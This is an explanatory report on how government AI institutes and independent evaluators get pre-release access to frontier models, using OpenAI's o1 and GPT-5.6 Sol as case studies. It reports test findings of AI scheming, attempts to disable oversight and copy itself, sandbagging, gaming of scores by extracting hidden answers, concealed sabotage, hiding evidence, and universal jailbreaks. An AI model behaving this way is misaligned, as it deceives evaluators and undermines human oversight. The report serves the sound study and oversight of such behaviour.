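# Government Institutes and Independent Evaluators as Recipients of Pre-Release Access to AI Models

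## What pre-release access is and who receives it

Pre-release access is permission for an outside body to use or examine an AI model before the public can. Companies that build AI models test them before release, and since 2023 several have also let outsiders do so. The recipients are mainly government institutes, which are state bodies that test AI models, and independent evaluators, which are non-government organisations that test models they did not build. The main government institutes are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and had been renamed again by November 2026. Independent evaluators include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research.

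The usual argument for giving outsiders early access is that a developer may overlook faults in its own product or have reasons to play them down. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the first reason, that outside assessments "protect against blind spots". Testing before release leaves the developer time to strengthen safeguards or delay the launch. Developers limit what they share, however, because of the risk of leaks and the staff time that outside testers take up.

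### What a tester can be given

A tester might give a new model 100 hacking exercises to find out whether it could help someone break into a company's network. The meaning of the score depends on what the developer has shared.

Testers most often use a near-final model through an API, an interface through which their software sends the model text and receives its replies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this black-box access, because the tester sees only what goes in and what comes out, and describes it as typical of most outside evaluations. If a model solves 20 of 100 exercises, the tester can conclude that it is able to solve at least 20. The 80 failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the skill or refused, a filter may have blocked the reply, or the tester may have worded the requests badly.

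A safeguards-off model, which developers also call "helpful-only" or "rail-free", is a version without the usual refusals and filters. If it solves 45 exercises and the version with safeguards solves 20, the tester knows that the safeguards prevented the model from solving the other 25, and that anyone who bypasses them has the stronger model. For GPT-5, OpenAI let the organisations testing cybersecurity and biosafety try the model with and without its safeguards.

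Chain-of-thought access lets the tester read the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. In the 55 remaining failures, the text might show the model trying and getting stuck. It might also show the model concluding that it is probably being tested and then doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Successes need the same scrutiny. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model "solved" one task by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If a developer penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning, and a tester cannot detect this from the text alone. METR credited OpenAI for refraining from such training.

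Earlier checkpoints are snapshots of the model that the developer saves during training. If sandbagging is absent from one snapshot and present in the next, the tester can tell at which stage of training it arose, which tests of the finished model could not show. UK AISI has argued for testing at intervals, for instance whenever a model in training passes the previous best on general benchmarks. Apollo Research wants outsiders to study how scheming (a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) emerges in training. It reasons that detecting scheming does not differentiate companies' products, so one outside team can pool the expertise and serve several developers. However, the developer may change the model substantially after an early checkpoint, and the findings would then describe a version that is never released.

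Internal documents help testers interpret their results. If the documents show that the developer's own staff got the same model to solve 70 exercises with better tools, then the tester's 45 was an underestimate. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades this kind of disclosure from a bare yes-or-no assurance up to full reports and transcripts. METR once received a bare assurance from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Staff interviews reveal what nobody wrote down, for example that the 70 came from an experimental tool that customers will never get.

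The most extensive form of access is employee-like access, in which the tester uses the developer's internal tools and models and talks to its staff, much as the company's own risk team does, usually on the premises. This lets the tester assess the company as well as the model, for example whether anyone would notice if the model began breaking into networks while doing the company's own work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that a replica of the company's systems is a poor substitute, because an outsider can hardly verify that it matches a live system that changes constantly. METR piloted this form of access at Anthropic in March 2026, and OpenAI announced its own version for four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that November.

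The January 2026 taxonomy by Charnock and colleagues classes access to safeguards-off versions, checkpoints and reasoning text as black-box, since the tester never looks inside the model. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each piece of text it wrote, or the ability to train the model further on the tester's own data. In the example, a tester who trained the model on hacking manuals might raise its score from 45 to 60, a better estimate of what a determined attacker could get out of it. White-box access gives the tester access to all of the model's internal calculations. Developers hesitate to grant these deeper levels of access because a skilled outsider can work out details such as the model's size from the probabilities alone.

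Testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun the ones that failed, according to the same taxonomy. Apollo Research and UK AISI had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

### The two kinds of recipient

Independent evaluators received pre-release access before government institutes did. ARC Evals, then a project of the US nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. It became a separate nonprofit, METR, on 4 December 2023. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* begins with a report on GPT-4 and Claude dated 17 March 2023. Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, announced its founding on 29 May 2023.

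Governments followed in November 2023, when the UK hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the UK and the US each announced an AI safety institute. The UK institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025. Access came later. METR lists no further evaluation in partnership with a developer until GPT-4o in August 2024, the same month the US institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the 15 evaluation reports METR lists up to September 2026, it produced 12 in partnership with developers. The other three cover Chinese models, which METR tested without the companies' involvement.

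Government institutes and independent evaluators have little in common legally. The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce. Each answers to a politician, who can redirect its work. Each is also covered by a freedom of information act, which lets people outside government request its records. Officials can withhold trade secrets, material a company supplied in confidence, and anything that touches national security, so a request is unlikely to produce raw test results. But officials must reply, normally within 20 working days, and a requester can challenge a refusal, in the UK with the Information Commissioner and in the US eventually in court.

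No such act applies to independent evaluators, whose obligations come from their contracts with developers and their own policies. A requester could ask the UK institute for its copy of an email METR sent, but could not ask METR. Charnock, Williams and colleagues expect that courts could still order the disclosure of an evaluator's files, pointing to a federal court that ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report about a breach.

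The evaluators also differ in legal form. METR's *Privacy Notice* describes it as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, a US tax-exempt charity that must make its annual tax returns public. Apollo Research began under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that held its funds, but is no longer a nonprofit. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns (Apollo Research, 2026). The new company raised money from investors, bought the intellectual property it needed from the nonprofit entity at a price set by an outside valuer, and set up a team to sell tools that monitor AI agents. The nonprofit entity's future was still undecided at the time.

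This gives Apollo Research a commercial interest that METR lacks. Apollo planned to sell first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, a group likely to overlap with the developers whose models it evaluates. Its main safeguard is to reserve some board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free model access and usage from the companies it evaluates, so it also depends on developers' goodwill. OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, and some decline.

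### Six questions about any arrangement

Six questions bring out the differences between one access arrangement and another:

1. What did the developer share, and for how long?
2. Who has to keep it secret?
3. Who holds a security clearance?
4. What reaches the public?
5. Who can interfere with the findings?
6. What can an outsider do with the result?

Most secrecy in this field rests on confidentiality agreements, also called non-disclosure agreements, in which one party promises not to pass on what the other shows it. An evaluator who breaks one risks a lawsuit and the loss of access. The contract extracts that OpenAI published in November 2025 cover the outputs of unreleased models, anything the tester produced by using those models, and the terms of the agreement itself. The definition of an unreleased model includes versions and snapshots, so results from a model's safeguards-off version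 or early checkpoints remain confidential after the model launches, because the public never gets those versions. These are also the versions that tell a tester most. Another extract, however, ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

Evaluators also add their own confidentiality rules. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, gives each unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers working on an evaluation see what the model writes. Its policy warns staff that even confirming they lack access to a model reveals information, so a journalist who asks whether METR is testing a particular model should expect no answer. Apollo Research likewise aims to share sensitive information with as few people as is practical. Evaluators also need to keep some information from developers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary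 for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of held-out test questions. If these entered a developer's training data, the next model's score would no longer be a valid measure of its ability.

Only governments classify information. Officials mark it as secret under a formal scheme (the US levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret), and leaking it can be a crime. A security clearance lets a person the government has vetted see the classified information they need for their work. Evaluators need clearance when the answers to a test are classified, as with nuclear weapons design. Clearance gives no right to a company's secrets, so a cleared official still needs the developer's permission to use an unreleased model. An evaluator without clearance can read the developer's most sensitive files under contract. METR's background checks on new staff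 are employer screening, not security clearances.

In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues list four possible levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Summaries often appear in the system card, a document that the developer publishes with a model and whose wording it controls.

A developer can interfere with a report through a redaction right, which lets it remove information, or a veto, which lets it stop the report altogether. Anthropic had both over the October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR. The review discloses this in a redaction statement, a public note on whether the developer removed text and whether the conclusions depended on it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed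 none of their conclusions. Under its agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Campaigners, journalists and legislators can quote a detailed report with a redaction statement against a developer's own claims. A summary in a system card gives them only the developer's account of what the tester found. If nothing is published and the agreement itself is confidential, they cannot tell whether the evaluator found nothing, lacked permission to publish, or never had access. Apollo Research obtained a partial remedy for its four-month pilot inside OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo may publicly describe the conditions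 and limits of its work.

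## One model, several outside testers: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Four outside bodies tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December 2024: the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, now CAISI), UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research. They all worked on versions of the same model, so the differences in what the public learned come largely from the testers and their terms with OpenAI. The same four tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of mid-2026, so comparing the two models also shows how access, testing time and publication changed over a year and a half.

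o1 is history. It was an early reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. When it came out, it ranked first of 86 models on the capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *o1*, it now ranks 124th of 248. Its scores matter here only for who obtained them and how they reached the public.

### The tests of o1

CAISI and UK AISI ran separate tests and wrote a joint technical report. In it, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described a limited period of access before the release but did not give the number of days. Staff began with a small set of practice tasks, looked for faults that were limiting the model's performance, and adjusted their prompts and software. They then ran the full set of tests, fixed more faults and ran the full set again. There were many faults to fix because the early version they had received struggled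 to use software tools and format its output. The institutes warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher, and that users with more time would probably find ways to improve the model's performance.

In cybersecurity, CAISI used 40 public hacking challenges from professional competitions and gave the model ten attempts at each. o1 solved 45% of them at least once, while the best existing model tested solved 35%. The average success rates on a single attempt were 35% and 30%. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and found no improvement. On tasks it rated suitable for a technical non-expert, o1 solved 79% and the best existing model 90%. Both solved 46% of the "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks.

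The other subjects produced similar results. CAISI asked o1 to improve small machine-learning systems. With the best human result set at 100%, o1 averaged 48% and the best existing model 49%. On UK AISI's software engineering tasks, o1 succeeded half the time, against 67% for the best existing model. In biology, CAISI found that o1 did about as well as existing models on multiple-choice research questions, and better when it could use bioinformatics software. UK AISI decided not to publish its biology findings, so a government institute can withhold results whatever the developer wants.

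CAISI also got help from other parts of the US government. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the records of o1's hacking attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. National Security Agency staff hold security clearances, and independent evaluators can't get their help as readily. The hacking challenges were public, though, so running them required no classified knowledge.

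The institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before the release. OpenAI (2024) mentioned the institutes' tests in one sentence of the system card published with the model, and noted that the card did not include them. On 18 December, 13 days after the release, the institutes published a short summary and a technical report of more than 30 pages, both written by their own staff. In the report, they tell readers not to take the results as an indication of whether o1 was safe or fit for release.

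The two documents differ on one figure, o1's score on the apprentice tasks. The technical report gives 46%, but *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the summary on the website of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, gives 36%. At 46%, o1 matched the best existing model, whereas 36% would put it well behind. NIST updated the page in February 2025, but it still gives 36%. Readers can catch a mistake like this only when the tester publishes the full report as well as the summary.

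METR had a different problem, a lack of time. In September 2024 it had about ten days to test two forerunners of o1, o1-preview and o1-mini, on tasks that measure how well a model works on its own and how well it does AI research. METR found that neither exceeded the best public model it had evaluated, but it could not confidently set an upper limit on their abilities. Small changes to METR's own software had raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. A tester in that position knows what the model did but can rule out little else, and developers and governments mainly want pre-release tests to rule out capabilities. For o1 itself, OpenAI gave METR an earlier checkpoint than the version it released, and included METR's results in its system card.

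Apollo Research tested o1 for deception in invented situations where the model's goal clashed with what its developers wanted. It watched for attempts by the model to switch off oversight, copy itself elsewhere or alter data, then questioned the model to see whether it would deny what it had done. *A Science of Scheming*, a page that collects Apollo's evaluations, reports that o1 was capable of basic scheming and used it as a strategy. OpenAI's system card also included these findings. On the same day, Apollo published its own study of six leading models, which found several of them capable of scheming when strongly nudged towards a goal. OpenAI has since listed Apollo's report on o1 among the works it reviewed for confidentiality and accuracy before publication.

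On release day, the public had the independent evaluators' results, mostly in a document that OpenAI controlled. The governments published their results almost two weeks later, in their own words and in much more detail.

### OpenAI's terms for testers in 2025

The time OpenAI gave outside testers became a public dispute in April 2025, when it released o3, a successor to o1. METR wrote in its report that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time, using only simple agent software, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. A few days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety.

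OpenAI gave more detail later in 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, surveyed developers about their safety practices. OpenAI answered the questions on outside testing for one model, o3. It said the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release was "more than two weeks", choosing from a list that also offered more than three weeks and more than five. This implies that no tester had o3 for more than three weeks, which is less than the 20 business days in the European code of practice. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, said its longest period was more than three weeks but preferred not to name its testers. xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

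OpenAI's answers also show how the testers had divided the work. CAISI tested cyber and biological capabilities. UK AISI tested cyber, biology, chemistry and autonomy, along with an early version of the safeguards. METR measured autonomy and reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task instead of doing it), and Apollo Research tested for scheming and deception. At this point only the independent evaluators were examining whether the model misbehaved of its own accord, while the government institutes were examining what a malicious user could do with it.

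The deepest access OpenAI reported for o3 was to a version of the model with safeguards off. Evaluators could send more requests than ordinary customers, up to a cap. On request, and where technically feasible, OpenAI would not keep records of their tests, which helps evaluators keep their questions private.

Evaluators could publish freely about tests they ran on the released model, but results from before release were confidential, and publishing them required OpenAI's prior approval. For system cards, OpenAI either printed excerpts agreed with the evaluator or wrote its own summary, which it showed to the evaluator before release. In both cases OpenAI kept "the final say" over what went into the card.

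The contract extracts that OpenAI released in November 2025 match these answers. Evaluators need OpenAI's written approval for any publication that draws on their work for the company, which in effect gives OpenAI a veto over results obtained before release. OpenAI said it reviews these texts for confidential information and factual accuracy. The accuracy review is more intrusive because it lets OpenAI contest the findings themselves. In practice, evaluators can avoid most of these restrictions by repeating their tests on the public model and publishing those results, but only after release.

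### The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers on 26 June 2026 and to everyone on 9 July. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the US government, which had seen the company's plans and the model's capabilities in advance, requested the limited preview. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent officials the names of proposed customers and the officials gave feedback. OpenAI agreed to this arrangement but objected to it becoming the "long-term default".

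METR published its evaluation on the first day of the preview. METR had access to the final checkpoint, a version with safeguards turned off, the raw chain of thought, and a setup guide that OpenAI had written for outside assessors. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk and told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon. This is the length of task, counted in the hours a human would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. The attempt largely failed, because the model kept cheating. In some cases it hid code in its draft answers that revealed what the secret tests were checking. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating:

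- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, the estimate is more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It instead based its central safety conclusion, that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

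METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported the model's misbehaviour, since that suggested it would catch more serious misbehaviour. METR said it would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. According to METR, their review did not change its conclusions or tone.

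UK AISI had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol and tested it on more subjects than it had o1. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) reports the results. On expert-level hacking challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 85%, though the margins of error overlap. The difference was clearer in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which GPT-5.6 Sol completed in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. UK AISI judged that the new model could attack small, poorly defended company networks if someone had already given it a way in and directed it to do so. It added that its simulated networks were smaller and simpler than real ones.

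UK AISI now also tested for misbehaviour. It gave the model AI safety research tasks and confirmed no cases in which the model started sabotage. When UK AISI placed the model partway through tasks where sabotage was already under way, the model actively continued it about 1% of the time. In 76% of those cases, the model reasoned about the sabotage privately without mentioning it to the user. UK AISI could establish this only because OpenAI had let it read the full chain of thought.

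The least flattering results concerned the safeguards. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. These are methods of getting past a model's safeguards that work for many different requests. OpenAI worked to block the methods UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI published all of this in its own system card, so it has little room to dispute campaigners who quote it.

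Apollo Research compared GPT-5.6 Sol with earlier OpenAI models for deception, scheming and sabotage, and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming. In 16% of samples, GPT-5.6 Sol commented that it was undergoing an alignment test, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the lower figure could mean the model notices tests less often, or that it notices them just as often without writing it down. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, the model misunderstood what was being measured in about 70% of samples.

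The card includes results from two more independent evaluators. Irregular, a security company, tested the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in current software and hardware. The model solved 19 of 197 challenges. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, tested two pre-release checkpoints and a version with its safeguards off. It concluded that the model could give substantial help to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. SecureBio also published its own *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which compares the model's scores with those of experts with doctorates.

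CAISI also tested the model, but outsiders cannot tell what it tested, what it found, or whether its findings affected the release date. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the testing based on one unnamed source, who said that OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. The same source described the outcome as a green light for a wide release. A White House official rejected that description, saying that companies need no permission to release a model and that any testing is voluntary. OpenAI's system card has separate sections for UK AISI, METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, but none for CAISI, which was by then under a June 2026 US order to stop publishing test results.

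### Access, time and publication compared

Access improved the most. In 2024 the institutes tested an early version of o1 that had trouble with basic tools, and METR tested a checkpoint earlier than the released model. In 2026 METR had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without safeguards. UK AISI read that model's full chain of thought, which it had not been able to do for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4, so it advised caution in comparing the models. It could also inspect the safeguards' internals, including the exact wording of the policy they enforced and the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations.

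No one has published how long METR, UK AISI, Apollo Research or CAISI had with GPT-5.6 Sol. The four private companies that OpenAI hired to attack the safeguards began on 3 June and worked for more than a month, much longer than anyone had with o3. The government's request for a limited preview also allowed more time for testing. OpenAI continued testing during the 13 days between the preview and the full release, and according to Axios's source, "additional testing" by CAISI came before the wide release. But OpenAI regarded the preview as an exception, and the published accounts contain no guarantee of a minimum testing period for the next model.

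The biggest reversal was in publication. The table shows where each tester's results appeared.

| Tester | o1 (2024) | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Joint report with UK AISI, 13 days after release | No published results |
| UK AISI | Joint report with CAISI, 13 days after release | OpenAI's system card |
| METR | OpenAI's system card | Its own summary, 13 days before the full release, and a shorter version in OpenAI's system card |
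| Apollo Research | OpenAI's system card, and its own study the same day | OpenAI's system card, and one sentence on its own site |

In 2024, the government institutes published the fullest first-hand account of outside testing of o1. In 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, published the fullest one for GPT-5.6 Sol, before most people could use the model. UK AISI still publishes about OpenAI's models. Its page *Updates on AISI's work* lists posts on GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities and, from September 2026, on the newer GPT-6 Astra, but none on its pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

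The difference between governments and nonprofits does not fully explain the contrast with CAISI. A government institute can publish detailed reports, as both institutes did for o1, but a later government can tell it to stop publishing them. An evaluator like METR does not face such orders, though OpenAI could have blocked parts of its report. A campaigner can at least send CAISI a freedom of information request, which METR would be free to ignore.

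### Apollo Research's route through the system card

Apollo Research publishes most of its pre-release findings through the developers. Its list of system cards has 16 entries, from GPT-4o in August 2024 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Twelve are for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Apollo runs the tests and reports the results to the developer, which publishes a section on them when it releases the model. Apollo then posts an entry on its own website that names the subjects it tested and gives the main finding in a sentence or two.

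This route has advantages. A system card appears on the day of release, when journalists are paying attention, and the developer can hardly dismiss findings it has published itself. Developers have also published unfavourable findings. In May 2025 Apollo found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In September 2025 it found that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sandbagging. In May 2026 it found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate it had observed of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which makes good behaviour in the test harder to trust.

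The drawback is that readers depend on the developer for the details. In its own entry on GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo reports that it found no evidence of a substantially higher risk. The 16% and 43% figures, the warning about how to interpret them and the model's confusion about the purpose of the tests appear in OpenAI's card, in text that OpenAI wrote or approved. OpenAI's contract would have allowed it to omit these details, and readers of Apollo's site would then not have known they existed.

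An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict if it disagrees with how its work will be used or doubts that it has learned enough. Apollo Research "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, according to its entry for the model. The entry gives no reason, but Anthropic explained in the model's system card that in early tests the model so often remarked that it was being evaluated that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Those experiments would have taken more time than a release schedule usually allows. The public learned from the refusal that the usual tests no longer worked on this model, which a bland summary would have hidden.

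### What a developer's summary leaves out

Readers can check OpenAI's summary of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation against the original, because both are public. OpenAI labelled the summary as its own and linked to METR's full text. It accurately reported that METR had detected an unusually high rate of cheating, that METR therefore did not consider the time horizon a robust measurement, and that METR judged the model incapable of fully automating AI research.

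However, the summary omits the numbers. It describes the measurement as unreliable but doesn't mention that the estimate ranges from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how one counts the cheating. It reduces METR's comparison with other public models, which put this one at the top, to "unusually high". It also omits METR's observation that the model concealed misbehaviour, and its report that some of OpenAI's own incidents involved attempts to have another copy of the model hide the evidence. Nor does it include METR's warning that a better-behaved successor might be a worse sign, or its note that OpenAI's lawyers had to approve the text.

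OpenAI also suggested that the cheating might come from the model following instructions better and from training meant to make it more persistent. That may be correct, and OpenAI reported elsewhere in the card that its own tests had found more misaligned behaviour than in GPT-5.5. But the explanation appears in a section headed with METR's name, so a hurried reader could easily mistake it for METR's. METR had raised a different possibility, that the wording of its prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats.

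No such check is possible for most of the other results in the card, because the testers published no full text. UK AISI is a partial exception. According to OpenAI's card, UK AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in its cyber tests, against 15% for GPT-5.5. A journalist relying on the card alone would conclude that the newer model cheats less. On 21 July, 12 days after the card, UK AISI published a study of cheating across several models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported its figures as 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.4% for GPT-5.5, so in that study the newer model did slightly worse. The two sets of tests may have covered different tasks, and the gaps are small enough that neither ranking may mean much.

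## The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI tested o1 and GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI agreed to let it. No UK law requires a developer to hand over a model, and the institute cannot fine a company or delay a launch. In this respect it is much like METR, although it is a government body and can ask the country's intelligence agencies for help.

### Status and agreements

UK AISI describes itself on its home page as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A directorate is a division of a ministry with no legal existence of its own, so ministers can rename it, move it, change its work or close it without a new law. They may already have moved it, since in October 2026 the government published a speech by the AI minister, Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), under the names of the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business,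 Innovation, Science and Trade.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its founding paper for the institute, gave it the job of informing policy, on the grounds that governments can regulate AI well only if they understand it better. The institute was never meant to be a regulator. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a new law would make developers' voluntary commitments binding and put the institute at arm's length from ministers. Two years later there was still no such law. In October 2026 UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the safety practices the institute thinks developers most urgently need, but added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". The same month, Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026), an article in the parliamentary magazine The House, asked whether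 the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

The institute relies on agreements with AI companies rather than legal powers. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Google DeepMind agreed to a research memorandum in December 2025, and Microsoft to a partnership in May 2026 that covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards. Memoranda of this kind record what both sides intend to do and are not normally legally enforceable. UK AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations".

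Developers voluntarily let the institute switch off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that the institute was the only non-American body Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company decided in April 2026 was too dangerous for general release. But a developer can withdraw such access at any time, and its own government can in effect do the same. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them, as Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

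### From "Safety" to "Security"

Ministers redirected the institute on 14 February 2025, when Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

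Critics objected most to that exclusion. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was concerned that the government had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. The institute had studied bias before, and its February 2024 account of its early work included racial bias in image generators. The timing also raised suspicions that the UK wanted to please the US government. Three days earlier, both countries had declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, where the US vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked what he saw as excessive caution about AI.

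Kyle replied that the institute's work "won't change" and that the new name was the logical next step. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. This is a fair description of the pre-release tests, which had always concentrated on cyber, biological and chemical risks and on what models could do without supervision. But it doesn't resolve the complaint about bias, because the government had no need to exclude that subject if it expected the work to stay the same.

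The institute's later publications are broader than its name suggests. Since the name change, it has studied how chatbots persuade people and whether they misinform voters, flatter users or say they are machines when asked. It has also tested how much AI speeds up office work. But none of the titles on its publication list mentions bias or discrimination, so campaigners on those subjects have little reason to expect its help.

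### Vetting and the National Cyber Security Centre

Everyone who joins the UK civil service goes through the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which covers identity, employment history, the right to work and unspent criminal convictions but is not a security clearance. The higher levels of vetting are the Counter-Terrorist Check, Security Check and Developed Vetting. Security Check allows regular access to Secret material and supervised access to some Top Secret material, and Developed Vetting allows frequent, unsupervised access to Top Secret material.

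In its job advertisements, the institute has required the baseline check, strongly preferred candidates who could pass the Counter-Terrorist Check, and sought higher clearance only for particular posts. Many of its researchers may therefore not be cleared for Secret material. A stricter rule would make recruitment harder, because Security Check normally requires about five years' residence in the UK and the institute competes for staff with AI companies around the world.

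An independent evaluator cannot obtain security clearance for its staff on its own, because UK vetting requires a sponsor, usually a government department or an approved contractor, that can show the person needs access. Staff at METR or Apollo Research could be cleared only if some part of the government wanted them to see classified material. The institute's staff, unlike an independent evaluator's employees, are Crown servants, who can be prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act 1989 for damaging disclosures about security or defence.

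The institute's closest link to the intelligence agencies is with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on cyberattacks and is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. UK AISI argued in 2024 that state bodies can build national security information into their tests in a way others cannot. A private group such as Irregular can build a simulated company network and count the steps a model completes. If the model finds an unusual route through it, the group can't compare that route with classified records of how hostile states break into real networks, or find out whether the intelligence agencies already know the technique. Similarly, government scientists know which step in making a nerve agent would defeat most amateurs, and they would be reluctant to tell an outside company, even to improve its tests.

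The work the two bodies have publicly described is more modest. It includes advice on how defenders can use AI and a 2025 proposal to handle methods of bypassing a model's safeguards much as the security industry handles software flaws. Any result that relied on classified information would probably stay classified, so outsiders cannot judge how much the link adds to the institute's tests.

### What the institute publishes

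The institute shares its findings with developers, ministers and the public. Developers see the most, including the methods that defeated their safeguards, so that they can fix those safeguards. Ministers receive advice that usually stays inside government, though Downing Street published a letter from the institute's directors to the prime minister in November 2026. The public sees only a selection, because the institute has from the beginning withheld proprietary and sensitive material, including some of its test questions.

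The institute's first technical results, published in May 2024, covered five models, identified only by the names of colours. The institute began naming models that November with a report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had tested with its US counterpart before release. Their joint report on o1 followed a month later.

The list of publications that UK AISI keeps on its website makes a rough count possible. Up to 26 October 2026, three entries named a model and stated that the institute had tested it before release:

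- the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024
- OpenAI's o1, in December 2024
- an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, alongside two models that were already public.

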